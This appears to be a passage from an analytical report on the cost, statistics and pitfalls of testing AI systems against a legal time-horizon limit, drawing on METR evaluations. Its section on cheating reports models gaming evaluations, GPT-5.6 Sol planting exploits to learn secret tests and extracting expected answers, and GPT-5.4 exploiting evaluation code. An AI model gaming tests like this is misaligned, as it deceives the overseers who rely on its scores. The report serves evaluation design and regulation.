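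If reviewers flagged the same share of runs in the 52-task test, they would have about 22 to examine, which would cost about $13,000 with two reviewers spending two hours on each. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Even examining a quarter of all runs would cost only about $47,000.

The regulator also has to examine failures, because a broken task that nobody can complete makes a system more likely to pass. When METR read through failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven tasks with problems, such as ambiguous instructions. Leaving them out raised the model's estimated horizon from 2 h 42 min to 3 h 28 min. Spending two hours reading one failed run of each task would add about $16,000 to the cost of the 52-task test.

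Long tasks may need people to score them. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two software projects that METR thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and staff scored the results by hand. If a person needs two hours to score each run, scoring all 312 runs would cost about $94,000. Scoring by program is cheaper, but it restricts the test to tasks with clearly defined results.

### The whole bill

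The table puts the parts together for one 8-hour task.

| Part | Assumption | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking | Three times the cost of one human completion | $3,600 |
| Baselines | Four attempts, paid in full | $4,800 |
| AI runs | Six runs at $13 to $120 per hour of task length | $620 to $5,760 |
| Review | Flagged runs and one failed run | about $550 |
| Total | | $9,600 to $14,700 |

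The total is two to three times the cost of the baselines alone. The next table shows this total multiplied by the number of tasks, assuming that every part of it grows in proportion to the limit.

| Times below the limit | 8-hour limit | 40-hour limit | 160-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.5–0.8 million | $2.5–3.8 million | $10–15 million |
| 1.5 | $1.4–2.2 million | $7–11 million | $29–44 million |
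| 1.25 | $4.8–7.3 million | $24–37 million | $95–146 million |
| 1.1 | $26–40 million | $130–200 million | $520–800 million |

The totals exclude the cost of staff to set up the model, choose a scaffold and keep the software running. Five people working for two weeks would add $60,000, which is a significant increase only for the smallest test. A regulator that reuses its tasks to test many systems would pay for writing the tasks and getting baselines only once, but would pay for the runs and their review each time.

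Testing a system whose time horizon is within a factor of 1.25 of an 8-hour limit costs about as much as testing one whose time horizon is within a factor of two of a 76-hour limit. The price of a test doubles when the limit doubles, and it quadruples when the gap to be detected between the time horizon and the limit, measured in doublings, is halved.

### How long a test takes

According to METR, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should take only about a day, but the software sometimes breaks, tasks need fixing, and staff have to restart runs and review the results. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation took two weeks. Eight days after receiving its first version of the model, METR learned that a bug might have affected the results and had to run the tests again.

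Longer tasks add only moderately to the time this work takes, because a regulator can run many copies of a system at once. METR finds that systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At four times human speed, a run takes 2 hours on an 8-hour task, 10 hours on a 40-hour task and 40 hours on a 160-hour task. Failed runs may last much longer, and METR's research-cost runs lasted five days. An evaluation at a 160-hour limit might therefore take three or four weeks, including one restart.

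Baselines take far longer, since each one lasts as long as the task. The 52-task test needs 208 attempts, or about ten each for 20 skilled people. Working full time, they would finish in two weeks at an 8-hour limit, ten weeks at a 40-hour limit and almost ten months at a 160-hour limit. To resolve a factor of 1.25 at 160 hours in the same ten months, the regulator would need about 190 people.

In METR's data, the doubling time for horizons is 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. During those ten months, the best AI systems' horizons would therefore grow about threefold at the slower rate and tenfold at the faster one. A regulator with 20 baseliners would have to start timing its tasks when the best systems' horizons were between 16 and 57 hours to have the tasks ready when those horizons reached 160 hours.

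## Stopping early and testing in stages

A regulator has to write its tasks and time people on them before a test begins, but it doesn't have to run every system on every task. If a system completes nine of its first ten 8-hour tasks, the regulator has little reason to run another 61 to find out whether the system's horizon is only 4 hours. A test that ends once the results are clear enough uses fewer tasks on average. The regulator has to choose the stopping rule in advance, because a tester who stops whenever the results favour one verdict will reach that verdict too often.

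### Wald's rule

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the standard rule for stopping early, the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses after every task. Here, one hypothesis is that the system is exactly at the 8-hour limit and completes 50% of 8-hour tasks. The other is that its horizon is 4 hours and it completes 35.4% of them.

The regulator keeps a running ratio, which is the probability of the results so far for a 4-hour system divided by their probability for a system at the limit. The ratio starts at 1. A 4-hour system fails 64.6% of the tasks and a system at the limit fails 50%, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 64.6/50, or 1.29. Each success multiplies it by 35.4/50, or 0.71. The test ends when the ratio reaches one of two bounds, which depend on the false-clearance rate α and the false-alarm rate β:

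$$\text{clear at}\quad \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = \frac{0.80}{0.05} = 16 \qquad\qquad \text{refuse at}\quad \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = \frac{0.20}{0.95} = 0.21$$

Any set of results that reaches the upper bound is at least 16 times as probable for a 4-hour system as for a system at the limit. So if 4-hour systems reach it 80% of the time, systems at the limit reach it at most 80/16, or 5%, of the time. The lower bound caps the false alarm rate in the same way.

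Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios. On that scale, a failure adds 0.256 to the running total and a success subtracts 0.344. The regulator clears the system at 2.77 and refuses clearance at −1.56. One possible test goes like this:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
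| Running total | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.52 | −0.87 | −1.21 | −0.95 | −1.30 | −1.64 |

The regulator stops after the tenth task and refuses clearance. These results are about five times as probable for a system at the limit as for a 4-hour system.

Clearing a system takes more tasks than refusing one because the upper bound is further from zero. Five successes in a row are enough to refuse a system. A system that fails every task is cleared after 11 tasks, and one that completes three along the way needs 15 failures, or 18 tasks in all.

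### How many tasks it takes on average

The average number of tasks in the test is the average final total divided by the average change in the total per task. For a 4-hour system, the total finishes at 2.77 in 80% of tests and at −1.56 in the other 20%, which averages 1.91. It rises by an average of 0.043 per task, so the test takes about 44 tasks on average. For a system at the limit, the total finishes at −1.34 on average and falls by an average of 0.044 per task, so the test takes about 30. The fixed test with the same error rates takes 71 tasks for every system.

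| True horizon | Average tasks, Wald's rule | Chance of clearance, Wald's rule | Chance of clearance, 71 fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 16 | >99% | >99% |
| 4 h | 44 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 h 20 min | 50 | 45% | 43% |
| 6 h 24 min | 44 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 h 16 min | 36 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 h (at the limit) | 30 | 5% | 5% |
| 16 h | 12 | <1% | <1% |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer tasks on average than the sequential probability ratio test when a system's horizon equals one of the two hypothesized values. The proof doesn't cover horizons between those values, where results don't consistently favor either one. Here, the average number of tasks peaks at about 51, for horizons a little over 5 hours.

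Those averages assume that the total lands exactly on a bound, but it moves in steps and usually lands a little beyond one. With Wald's bounds, the test therefore makes fewer errors than the regulator allowed (about 4% and 17% here) and uses four to six more tasks. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) gives exact figures for a similar test, of 30% against 50% success with both error rates set at 5%. That test needs up to 56.9 tasks on average with Wald's bounds, and up to 50.8 with bounds adjusted to give error rates of exactly 5%. A regulator could make the same adjustment by simulation, which would bring the averages back to about those in the table.

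Wald's rule can need more tasks on average than a fixed test when a system's true success rate lies between the two rates being tested and both errors must be very rare. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) compares tests that distinguish a 40% success rate from a 50% one. With both error rates at 5%, Wald's rule needs an average of 213 tasks for the least favourable system, and a fixed test needs 268. With both at 0.1%, Wald's rule needs 1,173 and the fixed test 944.

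A legislature worried about false clearance would probably lower only that error rate. If it allowed 0.1% false clearances and still accepted 20% false alarms, testing the 4-hour system would take about 117 tasks on average under Wald's rule, compared with more than 170 in a fixed test.

### Tests that run on and on

A regulator would need a bank of more than 44 tasks, because 44 is only the average and Wald's rule sets no maximum. About one in six tests of a 4-hour system would need more than 71 tasks. For a system midway between the hypotheses, about one test in a hundred would need more than 200. In the comparison of 40% and 50%, Novikov and colleagues found that one test in a hundred takes 835 tasks or more, three times as many as a fixed-size test.

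The regulator therefore needs a cap on the number of tasks and a default verdict for tests that reach it. Refusing clearance at the cap is consistent with presuming that a system is over the limit, and it can't add false clearances, but it lowers power. With a cap of 71 tasks, the 4-hour system's chance of clearance falls from 80% to about 65%. With a cap of 100 it is about 74%, and with 142 about 78%. To keep nearly all the power of the fixed test, the regulator needs a task bank about twice as large, although most systems will use only a fraction of it.

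Other stopping rules are less likely to need a very large number of tasks. In 1957 the statisticians Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss looked for the test that needs the fewest tasks on average in the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes a close approximation by Gary Lorden, which runs two of Wald's tests side by side, each comparing one of the hypotheses with a point between them. In the 40% against 50% example, the optimal test that Novikov and colleagues computed for Kiefer and Weiss's problem averages 189 tasks in the worst case. It takes 409 tasks or more one time in a hundred, and never more than 744. This would suit a regulator that has to budget for every test, and the rule fits on a printed table of pass marks.

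### Conditions and limits

Early stopping doesn't narrow the unresolved band. The last two columns of the table of averages are almost the same, so a system at 6 h 24 min has about a one-in-five chance of being cleared with either test. To clear the 5 h 20 min system 80% of the time, the regulator would have to replace the 4-hour hypothesis with one of 5 h 20 min. Wald's rule would then take about 126 tasks on average, compared with about 201 in the fixed test. The number of tasks needed still grows with the inverse square of the distance from the limit. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper ways to run AI benchmarks, also warns that telling similar models apart may take almost the full benchmark.

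The tasks must come in random order. If the hardest came first, a system could fail 11 in a row and pass the test before reaching a task it could do. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) requires random order for the stopping software he wrote for the UK AI Security Institute. He notes that Inspect, the evaluation framework METR now uses, doesn't shuffle tasks by default. A regulator should also avoid drawing several tasks from one family, since their results tend to be correlated.

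Runs of the same task tend to agree, so the running total should count tasks rather than runs. A regulator that runs each task *K* times should divide the task's combined contribution by 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between runs. With six runs per task and a correlation of 0.7, the divisor is 4.5, and the 4-hour system needs about 33 tasks on average.

Much of the reported saving from stopping rules comes from making fewer repeat runs. Pilditch planned ten attempts at each of about 200 questions, and his rule would have cut between 57% and 97% of the attempts across nine settings. It would have cut the least when scores were in the middle of the range, where a system near a 50% limit always scores. His rule also stops once an estimate is precise enough, whatever its value, whereas a regulator only needs to know which side of the limit the system is on.

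Stopping early saves runs and their review, and keeps the unused tasks secret for the next system, but it doesn't save the cost of writing and timing the task bank. It can also lengthen the evaluation. If a system works at four times human speed, 44 tasks of 8 hours take about 88 hours one after another, but a regulator that runs all 71 tasks at once could finish in a few hours. Batches of ten are a reasonable compromise, because they use only about five more tasks on average than checking after every task, and checking less often doesn't raise the error rates.

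### What pass-or-fail exams have learned

The closest established practice is the computerised exam that decides only whether a candidate passes. The examiners try out a bank of questions on a sample of people and fit an S-shaped curve to each question, relating a candidate's ability to the chance of a correct answer. During the exam, the computer picks the questions that give the most information at the pass mark. After each answer, it updates a ratio that compares how likely the answers so far would be from a candidate just above the mark and from one just below. The range of ability between these two levels is the *indifference region*, where the examiners accept that they can't reliably tell candidates apart.

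Eggen (2008), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing*, traces the method to Richard Ferguson, who in 1969 used Wald's rule as if all questions were equally hard. From 1983, starting with Mark Reckase, researchers built versions in which each question has its own difficulty. A regulator needs the later kind because its tasks won't all take exactly 8 hours. If the slope is 0.6, a failure on a 4-hour task adds 0.344 to the total and a success subtracts 0.256, while on an 8-hour task a failure adds 0.256 and a success subtracts 0.344.

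Eggen reports a simulation with 250 mathematics questions and 5,000 simulated candidates, each of whom answered at most 25 questions. With both error rates set at 5%, the exam averaged 23.2 questions when the indifference region was narrow and 11.4 when it was twice as wide. About 95% of the verdicts were correct in both cases, probably because most candidates were well away from the pass mark. The narrow region saved hardly any questions compared with the maximum of 25, which fits the calculation for systems near a legal limit.

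The exact method of choosing questions matters less. *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing* (2000) compared three measures of how informative a question is and found very small differences in test length and accuracy. A regulator that picks tasks near the limit can therefore use a simple selection rule.

Exams also use a simpler form of early stopping called *curtailment*. The test ends when further answers can't change the verdict. In the fixed 71-task test, a system passes if it completes at most 28 tasks, so the regulator can stop at the 29th success or the 43rd failure. This saves about 13 tasks for a system at the limit and about six for the 4-hour system, with no change in the error rates. A looser version stops when a change of verdict is possible but unlikely. Eggen cites an example in which this cut the number of questions by a further 20% with no loss of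 accuracy.

According to *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2007), a candidate very near the pass mark can use up the whole question bank without a verdict. Thompson suggests stopping when the remaining questions could no longer settle the result, and considers this easier to defend in court than an arbitrary maximum number of questions. Thompson also notes that the questions most informative at the pass mark come up most often, so candidates are more likely to learn them in advance.

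The curves can be wrong. When Reckase simulated answers with one type of curve and scored them with a simpler one, the effective pass mark fell by 1.5 units on the ability scale, which would be almost three times the spread between candidates in Eggen's population. A wrong slope causes a similar error in a test that relies on short tasks. Calibrating the questions can take up to 1,000 people, and no regulator has 1,000 AI systems to try its tasks on, so it has to use human working time as a measure of difficulty.

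### Looking at the results twice

If the regulator runs large batches or needs a committee to approve each verdict, it can check the results a fixed number of times instead of after every task. Each check is another chance for a lucky result, so the usual pass mark of 1.64 standard errors below 50% is too lenient. Applying it after 40 tasks and again after 80 would raise the false clearance rate from 5% to about 8%, and five equally spaced checks would raise it to about 13%.

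*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends the statistician Stuart Pocock's correction, which uses the same stricter mark at every look. For two looks, the mark is 1.88 standard errors. Each look alone would then give about 3% false clearances, but the two together give 5% rather than 6%, because a system that is lucky at the first look is often lucky at the second. The full test grows from 71 tasks to about 80, but a 4-hour system passes at the halfway point about half the time, so testing it takes about 60 tasks on average. The correction assumes that the tasks are independent and that the regulator fixes the number of looks in advance.

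### Short tasks first, long tasks if needed

The two looks can also use different tasks. Most systems a regulator tests may be far from the limit, and 2-hour tasks can show that for many of them. Only the doubtful cases then need 8-hour tasks.

Suppose the regulator allows a 2.5% chance of false clearance at each of two stages. The total chance can't exceed 5%, even if a system's results at the two stages are related. The first stage has 80 two-hour tasks, each run once. A system at the limit completes 77% of them if the slope is 0.6 and 73% if it is 0.5. A cautious regulator would assume 0.5 and clear a system that completes 50 or fewer tasks. A system at the limit does that 2.5% of the time if the slope is 0.5 and 0.3% of the time if it is 0.6.

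If the system completes 60 or more, the regulator refuses clearance. If it completes 51 to 59, it attempts 74 new 8-hour tasks and passes if it completes 28 or fewer of them. The second stage's false-clearance rate doesn't depend on the slope. The table assumes a slope of 0.6, and its last column gives the total human working time of the tasks used, which is 568 hours for the fixed test.

| True horizon | Cleared at stage 1 | Refused at stage 1 | Goes to stage 2 | Cleared in the end | Average task hours |
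|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 99% | <1% | 1% | >99% | 166 |
| 4 h | 39% | 3% | 58% | 80% | 503 |
| 5 h 20 min | 9% | 20% | 71% | 31% | 580 |
| 6 h 24 min | 2% | 42% | 56% | 9% | 492 |
| 8 h (at the limit) | <1% | 71% | 29% | 1% | 332 |
| 16 h | <1% | >99% | <1% | <1% | 162 |

The scheme needs less than a third of the fixed test's task hours for systems with time horizons of 2 and 16 hours, and slightly more for the system at 5 h 20 min. A system that goes through both stages uses 752 hours of tasks, a third more than the fixed test.

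The stages also make the test stricter than the law requires. A system at the limit passes only about 1% of the time at a slope of 0.6, and about 4% at 0.5, because most systems that would pass stage 2 by luck never reach it. The stages also lower the 5 h 20 min system's chance of passing from 43% to 31%.

The regulator could recover some of that by letting a developer appeal a refusal at stage 1 and pay for the 8-hour tasks. Appeals wouldn't break the 5% guarantee, because the two allowances of 2.5% add up to 5% even if no developer is refused at stage 1. But the guarantee would weaken if developers could keep taking stage 2 until they passed.

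## Errors that more tasks do not remove

The 5% cap on false clearances holds only if a test's errors are random, because only *chance error* shrinks as the regulator adds tasks. A *shared error*, such as the wrong slope in a test of 2-hour tasks, shifts every task's result in the same direction, so it is as large with 5,000 tasks as with 50.

Suppose a typical skilled person needs 1.2 times as long as the people who time the regulator's tasks. A task labelled 8 hours then really takes 9 h 36 min. A system exactly at the limit completes fewer than half of these tasks, and the test measures its horizon as 6 h 40 min. The table shows how often that system passes if the regulator doesn't know about the error, with six runs per task and a run correlation of 0.7.

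| Tasks | Chance of false clearance, no shared error | Chance of false clearance, 20% shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 5% | 16% |
| 151 | 5% | 30% |
| 497 | 5% | 65% |
| 2,725 | 5% | >99% |

The largest test almost always clears a system that it should almost always refuse. The regulator can't detect the mistake from the results, because a system with a horizon of 6 h 40 min would produce the same ones.

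### Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides of the limit

METR's headline time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 h 59 min. From the same runs, METR got 7 h 11 min when it left out the 34 public tasks and 7 h 38 min when it corrected for errors in the task lengths. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR also made both changes together and got 5 h 20 min.

The next table extends the comparison to four curves. METR reported the corrected horizons and the percentage change from each correction, so the uncorrected horizons marked "about" are calculated from those figures.

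| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, lengths corrected | Unpublished tasks | Unpublished tasks, lengths corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | about 7 h | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | about 5 h 50 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | about 7 h 30 min | 5 h 13 min |

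All four curves give a time horizon above 8 hours if the analyst uses every task and takes the task lengths as given. The other twelve estimates are below 8 hours.

None of the sixteen analyses would get the model cleared on METR's present tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours, which implies a standard error of about 0.95 doublings and a pass mark of about 2 h 40 min. But in a more precise test, the verdict would depend on the analysis. With 70 tasks of 8 hours, a regulator would clear a system measured at 5 h 20 min and refuse one measured at 11 h 59 min. Clearing a system measured at 7 h 11 min would take about 930 tasks, and clearing one measured at 7 h 38 min would take about 4,900.

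Part of this disagreement is chance error. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, and METR suspects that the 40% drop for Opus 4.6 mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a result. A bank with hundreds of long tasks would remove most of this chance error, but the errors in task lengths would remain if the regulator measured the new tasks in the same way as the old ones.

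The disagreements matter most for the newest systems, because their horizons are closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The choice of curve

METR's logistic fit becomes flatter when a system fails very easy tasks, because it picks the curve that makes the observed results most probable. On the logarithmic scale it uses, failing a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as much against a curve as failing one with a predicted 50% chance. With few very long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

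METR tried several ways around this. One method capped the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people also fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Another fitted a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis and treats a failure as a death. Others minimised the squared error, which limits the influence of any one surprising result, or averaged the success rates on tasks within a factor of two in length, without fitting a formula. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon.

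Predictions of held-out task families don't show which curve is right. The shared-slope fit did best, followed by the Weibull curve, most of the logistic fits and one of the methods that don't assume a formula, which all did about equally well.

A regulator whose tasks take 8 hours, or are balanced around 8 hours, avoids most of this problem because it does not need a curve to set the pass mark. An error in the curve would still affect its estimate of how many tasks to buy.

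Choosing the right tasks doesn't protect against a mistake in the software. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code penalised steep slopes when it fitted each curve. Statisticians often use such penalties, a technique called regularisation, to stop a fit from following noise, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. That tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak systems and lengthen those of strong ones. METR's correction lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. The news site Aigazine had reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to almost 98 hours, and the correction lowered that estimate by about 17%.

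With the full 20% error, a system with a true horizon of 6 h 24 min would have measured 8 hours. The mistake made a test stricter, which is the safer direction, but a regulator using the code would have unknowingly refused legal systems. METR's intervals did not reveal the error because METR calculated them by refitting the same penalised curve to resampled data.

### How long the tasks really take

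METR estimated the noise in single baselines, a factor of about 3 for 80% of them, by comparing several people's successful attempts at the same task. It estimated the noise in expert estimates, a factor of about 4 for 80% of them, by comparing early estimates with the times people later recorded.

Random errors in task-length labels partly cancel when a test has many tasks, but not completely, because the regulator also uses the labels to choose the tasks. Suppose the pool has half as many tasks at each doubling of length, so 4-hour tasks are four times as common as 16-hour tasks. Some tasks of each length will be mislabelled as 8 hours, and most of those will be 4-hour tasks. The table shows the typical true length of a task labelled 8 hours in such a pool, at the noise levels METR measured.

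| Source of the 8-hour label | Typical true length |
|---|---|
| Four successful baselines | 6 h 52 min |
| One successful baseline | 4 h 21 min |
| Expert estimate | 2 h 40 min |

Errors would be smaller if the number of tasks fell more slowly as task length increased. However, the lengths assigned to METR's long tasks depend heavily on estimates, and METR thinks most of the longest are probably overestimates for this reason.

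The effect weakens the case for timing fewer people per task. A few extra tasks can make up for the random error from stopping at the first successful baseline, but no number of them can make up for the gap between 4 h 21 min and 8 hours. A better way to avoid this gap is to choose tasks using one measurement and set their lengths using another. The regulator could pick tasks that an expert estimates will take about 8 hours, time people on them, and use only those times as the lengths, even when a task turns out to take 4 hours.

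METR uses a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It can't remove the noise from its existing task lengths, so it adds more noise and measures the effect.

1. METR measures how much noise the lengths already contain, separately for baselines and for estimates.
2. It adds further random noise to the lengths, makes 200 altered copies of the data at each noise level, and refits the horizon on every copy.
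3. It fits a smooth curve to the way the horizon changes as the noise grows, and extends the curve backwards to a point with no noise at all.

If λ is the added noise as a multiple of the noise already present, METR fits

$$\frac{\text{horizon with added noise}}{\text{observed horizon}} = e^{\beta\lambda}$$

and sets λ to −1, so the corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by $e^{-\beta}$. For Opus 4.6, this lowers the horizon by 36%, from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 38 min. On the same curve, doubling the noise would raise the horizon by about 57%.

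The weak point is the extrapolation back to less noise, because METR can only simulate data sets with more noise than the real one. The results also varied across simulations. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks is already there, Opus 4.6's measured horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR can't rule out a downward correction of between 0% and 60%, which would put the model's horizon between about 4 h 50 min and 12 hours.

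Two other results suggest that the correction is at least in the right direction. With a shared slope, the correction for Opus 4.6 is only 6%, so most of the inflation seems to come from noise flattening the model's own curve. When METR treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, recent systems' horizons fell by 10% to 15%. Some stayed above 8 hours, and METR takes this as a sign that the long horizons are not caused by a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

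Even if human times were measured perfectly, task lengths would depend on what is counted as human time. In its January post on the limits of the measure, METR says that different conventions could shift horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, arithmetic means would make task lengths about 25% longer than geometric means do. A system with a horizon of 6 h 24 min under geometric means would therefore be at an 8-hour limit under arithmetic means, and a statute that set the limit at "8 hours on average" would be ambiguous between the two. Treating a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the person spent on it would lengthen the tasks further, while hiring top engineers would shorten them.

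METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long a professional would need for similar work in their own job, because the people it times start with no knowledge of the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that these human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. A regulator could address this by hiring more people from more places, but not by giving the same people more tasks.

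### Cheating and broken tasks

Scoring can shift a result as much as timing can. METR counts it as cheating when a system exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs.

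| Treatment of cheating runs | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave them out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | not given |

Leaving the runs out is not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong system. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, which makes the highest figures hard to believe.

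All three estimates are above 8 hours, but they would fall on different sides of a 40-hour limit. GPT-5.4 may be above or below an 8-hour limit depending on whether exploits are counted. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a largely AI-generated news item by Smith, reports that METR's preliminary horizon for the model was 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the exploits counted.

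METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure suits its purpose, since a system that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the system may still be able to do it. In a certification test, failures count towards clearance, so a developer would benefit if its system were caught cheating on tasks it could have done honestly. The regulator could repair the loophole and rerun the task, which would add the cost of another run and some staff time. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often systems cheat, so the regulator would have to set the wording too.

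Broken tasks lower the measured time horizon. Leaving out seven of them raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from 2 h 42 min to 3 h 28 min, and METR found that GPT-5's rose by the same 28%. Broken tasks therefore hardly affect a comparison between the two models, but the whole error remains when either model is compared with a fixed legal limit.

METR found the seven tasks by reading only failed runs, which it calls a highly biased procedure. A reviewer who reads only failures can find undeserved failures but not undeserved successes, so every correction lengthens the horizon. When METR left out the seven tasks and also counted the model's cheating as success, the horizon was about 5 h 15 min, nearly twice the headline figure. In a test of a legal limit, the regulator should review successes and failures at the same rate, preferably without knowing which verdict the corrections would support.

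Even a few scoring mistakes can matter. At a slope of 0.6, a change of one percentage point in the success rate near 50% changes the horizon by almost 5%. If scoring wrongly turns 4 runs in every 100 from success to failure, it understates the horizon by a factor of 1.2. When METR re-scored about 4% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs on the longer task sets for cheating, the horizon shrank by a factor of almost 1.4.

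### The floor under the test's resolution

To put shared error into the task count, suppose the regulator believes that its test could make a horizon look up to 1.2 times shorter than it is. A system at the 8-hour limit might then measure 6 h 40 min. To keep false clearances at 5% in that case, the regulator has to set the pass mark as if the limit were 6 h 40 min. Every system below the limit is now closer to the line by log₂ 1.2, or 0.26 doublings. If *e* is the shared error in doublings, the number of tasks becomes

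$$n = \frac{24.7}{b^2\,(d-e)^2}\left(r+\frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance from the limit, *b* the slope, *r* the run correlation and *K* the number of runs per task. With a slope of 0.6, a run correlation of 0.7 and six runs, the counts are as follows.

| Times below the limit | No shared error | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 | 69 | 95 | about 300 |
| 1.5 | 151 | 257 | about 500 | impossible |
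| 1.25 | 497 | about 1,500 | about 15,000 | impossible |
| 1.1 | 2,725 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

A shared error of 20% nearly doubles the number of tasks needed to test the 4-hour system and multiplies the number for the 6 h 24 min system by 30, to 15,000. At the earlier figure of $9,600 to $14,700 per task, 15,000 tasks would cost $140 million to $220 million, and timing people on them would take about 240 person-years. A system at 6 h 40 min, where the limit is 1.2 times the time horizon, can't be distinguished from one at the limit at any budget. Neither can the 7 h 16 min system, which is even closer to the limit.

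This task count protects only against clearing a system that is above the limit. If the error makes horizons look longer, the 4-hour system's measured horizon is 4 h 48 min, and it passes the 95-task test less than half the time. Keeping an 80% chance of clearance then requires subtracting the error twice, which raises the count to about 230 tasks for the 4-hour system and 15,000 for the 5 h 20 min system. No number of tasks is enough for a system whose horizon is within a factor of 1.44 of the limit.

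An error of 20% seems optimistic for METR's current methods. The length correction is uncertain by far more than 20%, METR puts the effect of timing conventions above 25%, and scoring 4% of runs wrongly in one direction is enough to produce a 20% error alone. The four curves for Opus 4.6 differ by only 15% once METR corrects the task lengths, so errors from the curve and the lengths overlap, and adding them up would overstate the total. A regulator that set its own timing rules, kept its tasks near the limit and checked its scoring in both directions might achieve 20%.

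Careful timing soon becomes worth more than extra tasks. For the 6 h 24 min system, cutting the shared error from 20% to 10% reduces the number of tasks needed from about 15,000 to 1,500 and saves well over $100 million. For the 4-hour system, the same reduction saves 26 tasks, or about $250,000 to $380,000, which would pay for only a modest improvement in the timing.

### Fixing the method in advance

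A legislature could decide that it doesn't need the true horizon and define a system's horizon as the number that a stated procedure produces. The statute would fix the tasks, the timing rules, the curve and the treatment of cheating beforehand. Shared error would then disappear by definition, and the 52-task count would still hold. METR's January post similarly treats consistency as the most important thing in conventions for human time.

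Anyone with the Opus 4.6 runs could today choose among sixteen horizons after seeing which suited them. A fixed procedure would prevent that. Developers could also predict their results, and two regulators with the same runs would reach the same verdict.

Fixing the procedure would not make the verdict accurate. The legislature could adjust the limit to offset an error that lengthened every horizon by 30%, but in METR's results the size of the error varies between systems. METR's correction for task lengths hardly changes the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5 but shortens Opus 4.6's by more than a third. Cheating barely affects some models' horizons but changes GPT-5.6 Sol's more than twentyfold. Two equally capable systems could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit every time they were tested.

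The source of the tasks would also have to stay fixed. GPT-5's measured horizon was longer on the larger suite of January 2026, but those of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and its intervals don't account for such a change in source.

A procedure written into law is also harder to correct. If a statute had adopted METR's code in February 2026 with a limit of 12 hours, the best estimate for Opus 4.6 would have been above the limit, at about 14.5 hours. In March, after METR corrected its regularisation, the estimate would have been just below the limit, at 11 h 59 min. The legislature would have had to either enforce a known mistake or relax the limit by amendment. It could avoid this by fixing the method for each test and letting the regulator revise it on a schedule, provided the regulator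 ran the old and new versions on past systems before any change took effect.

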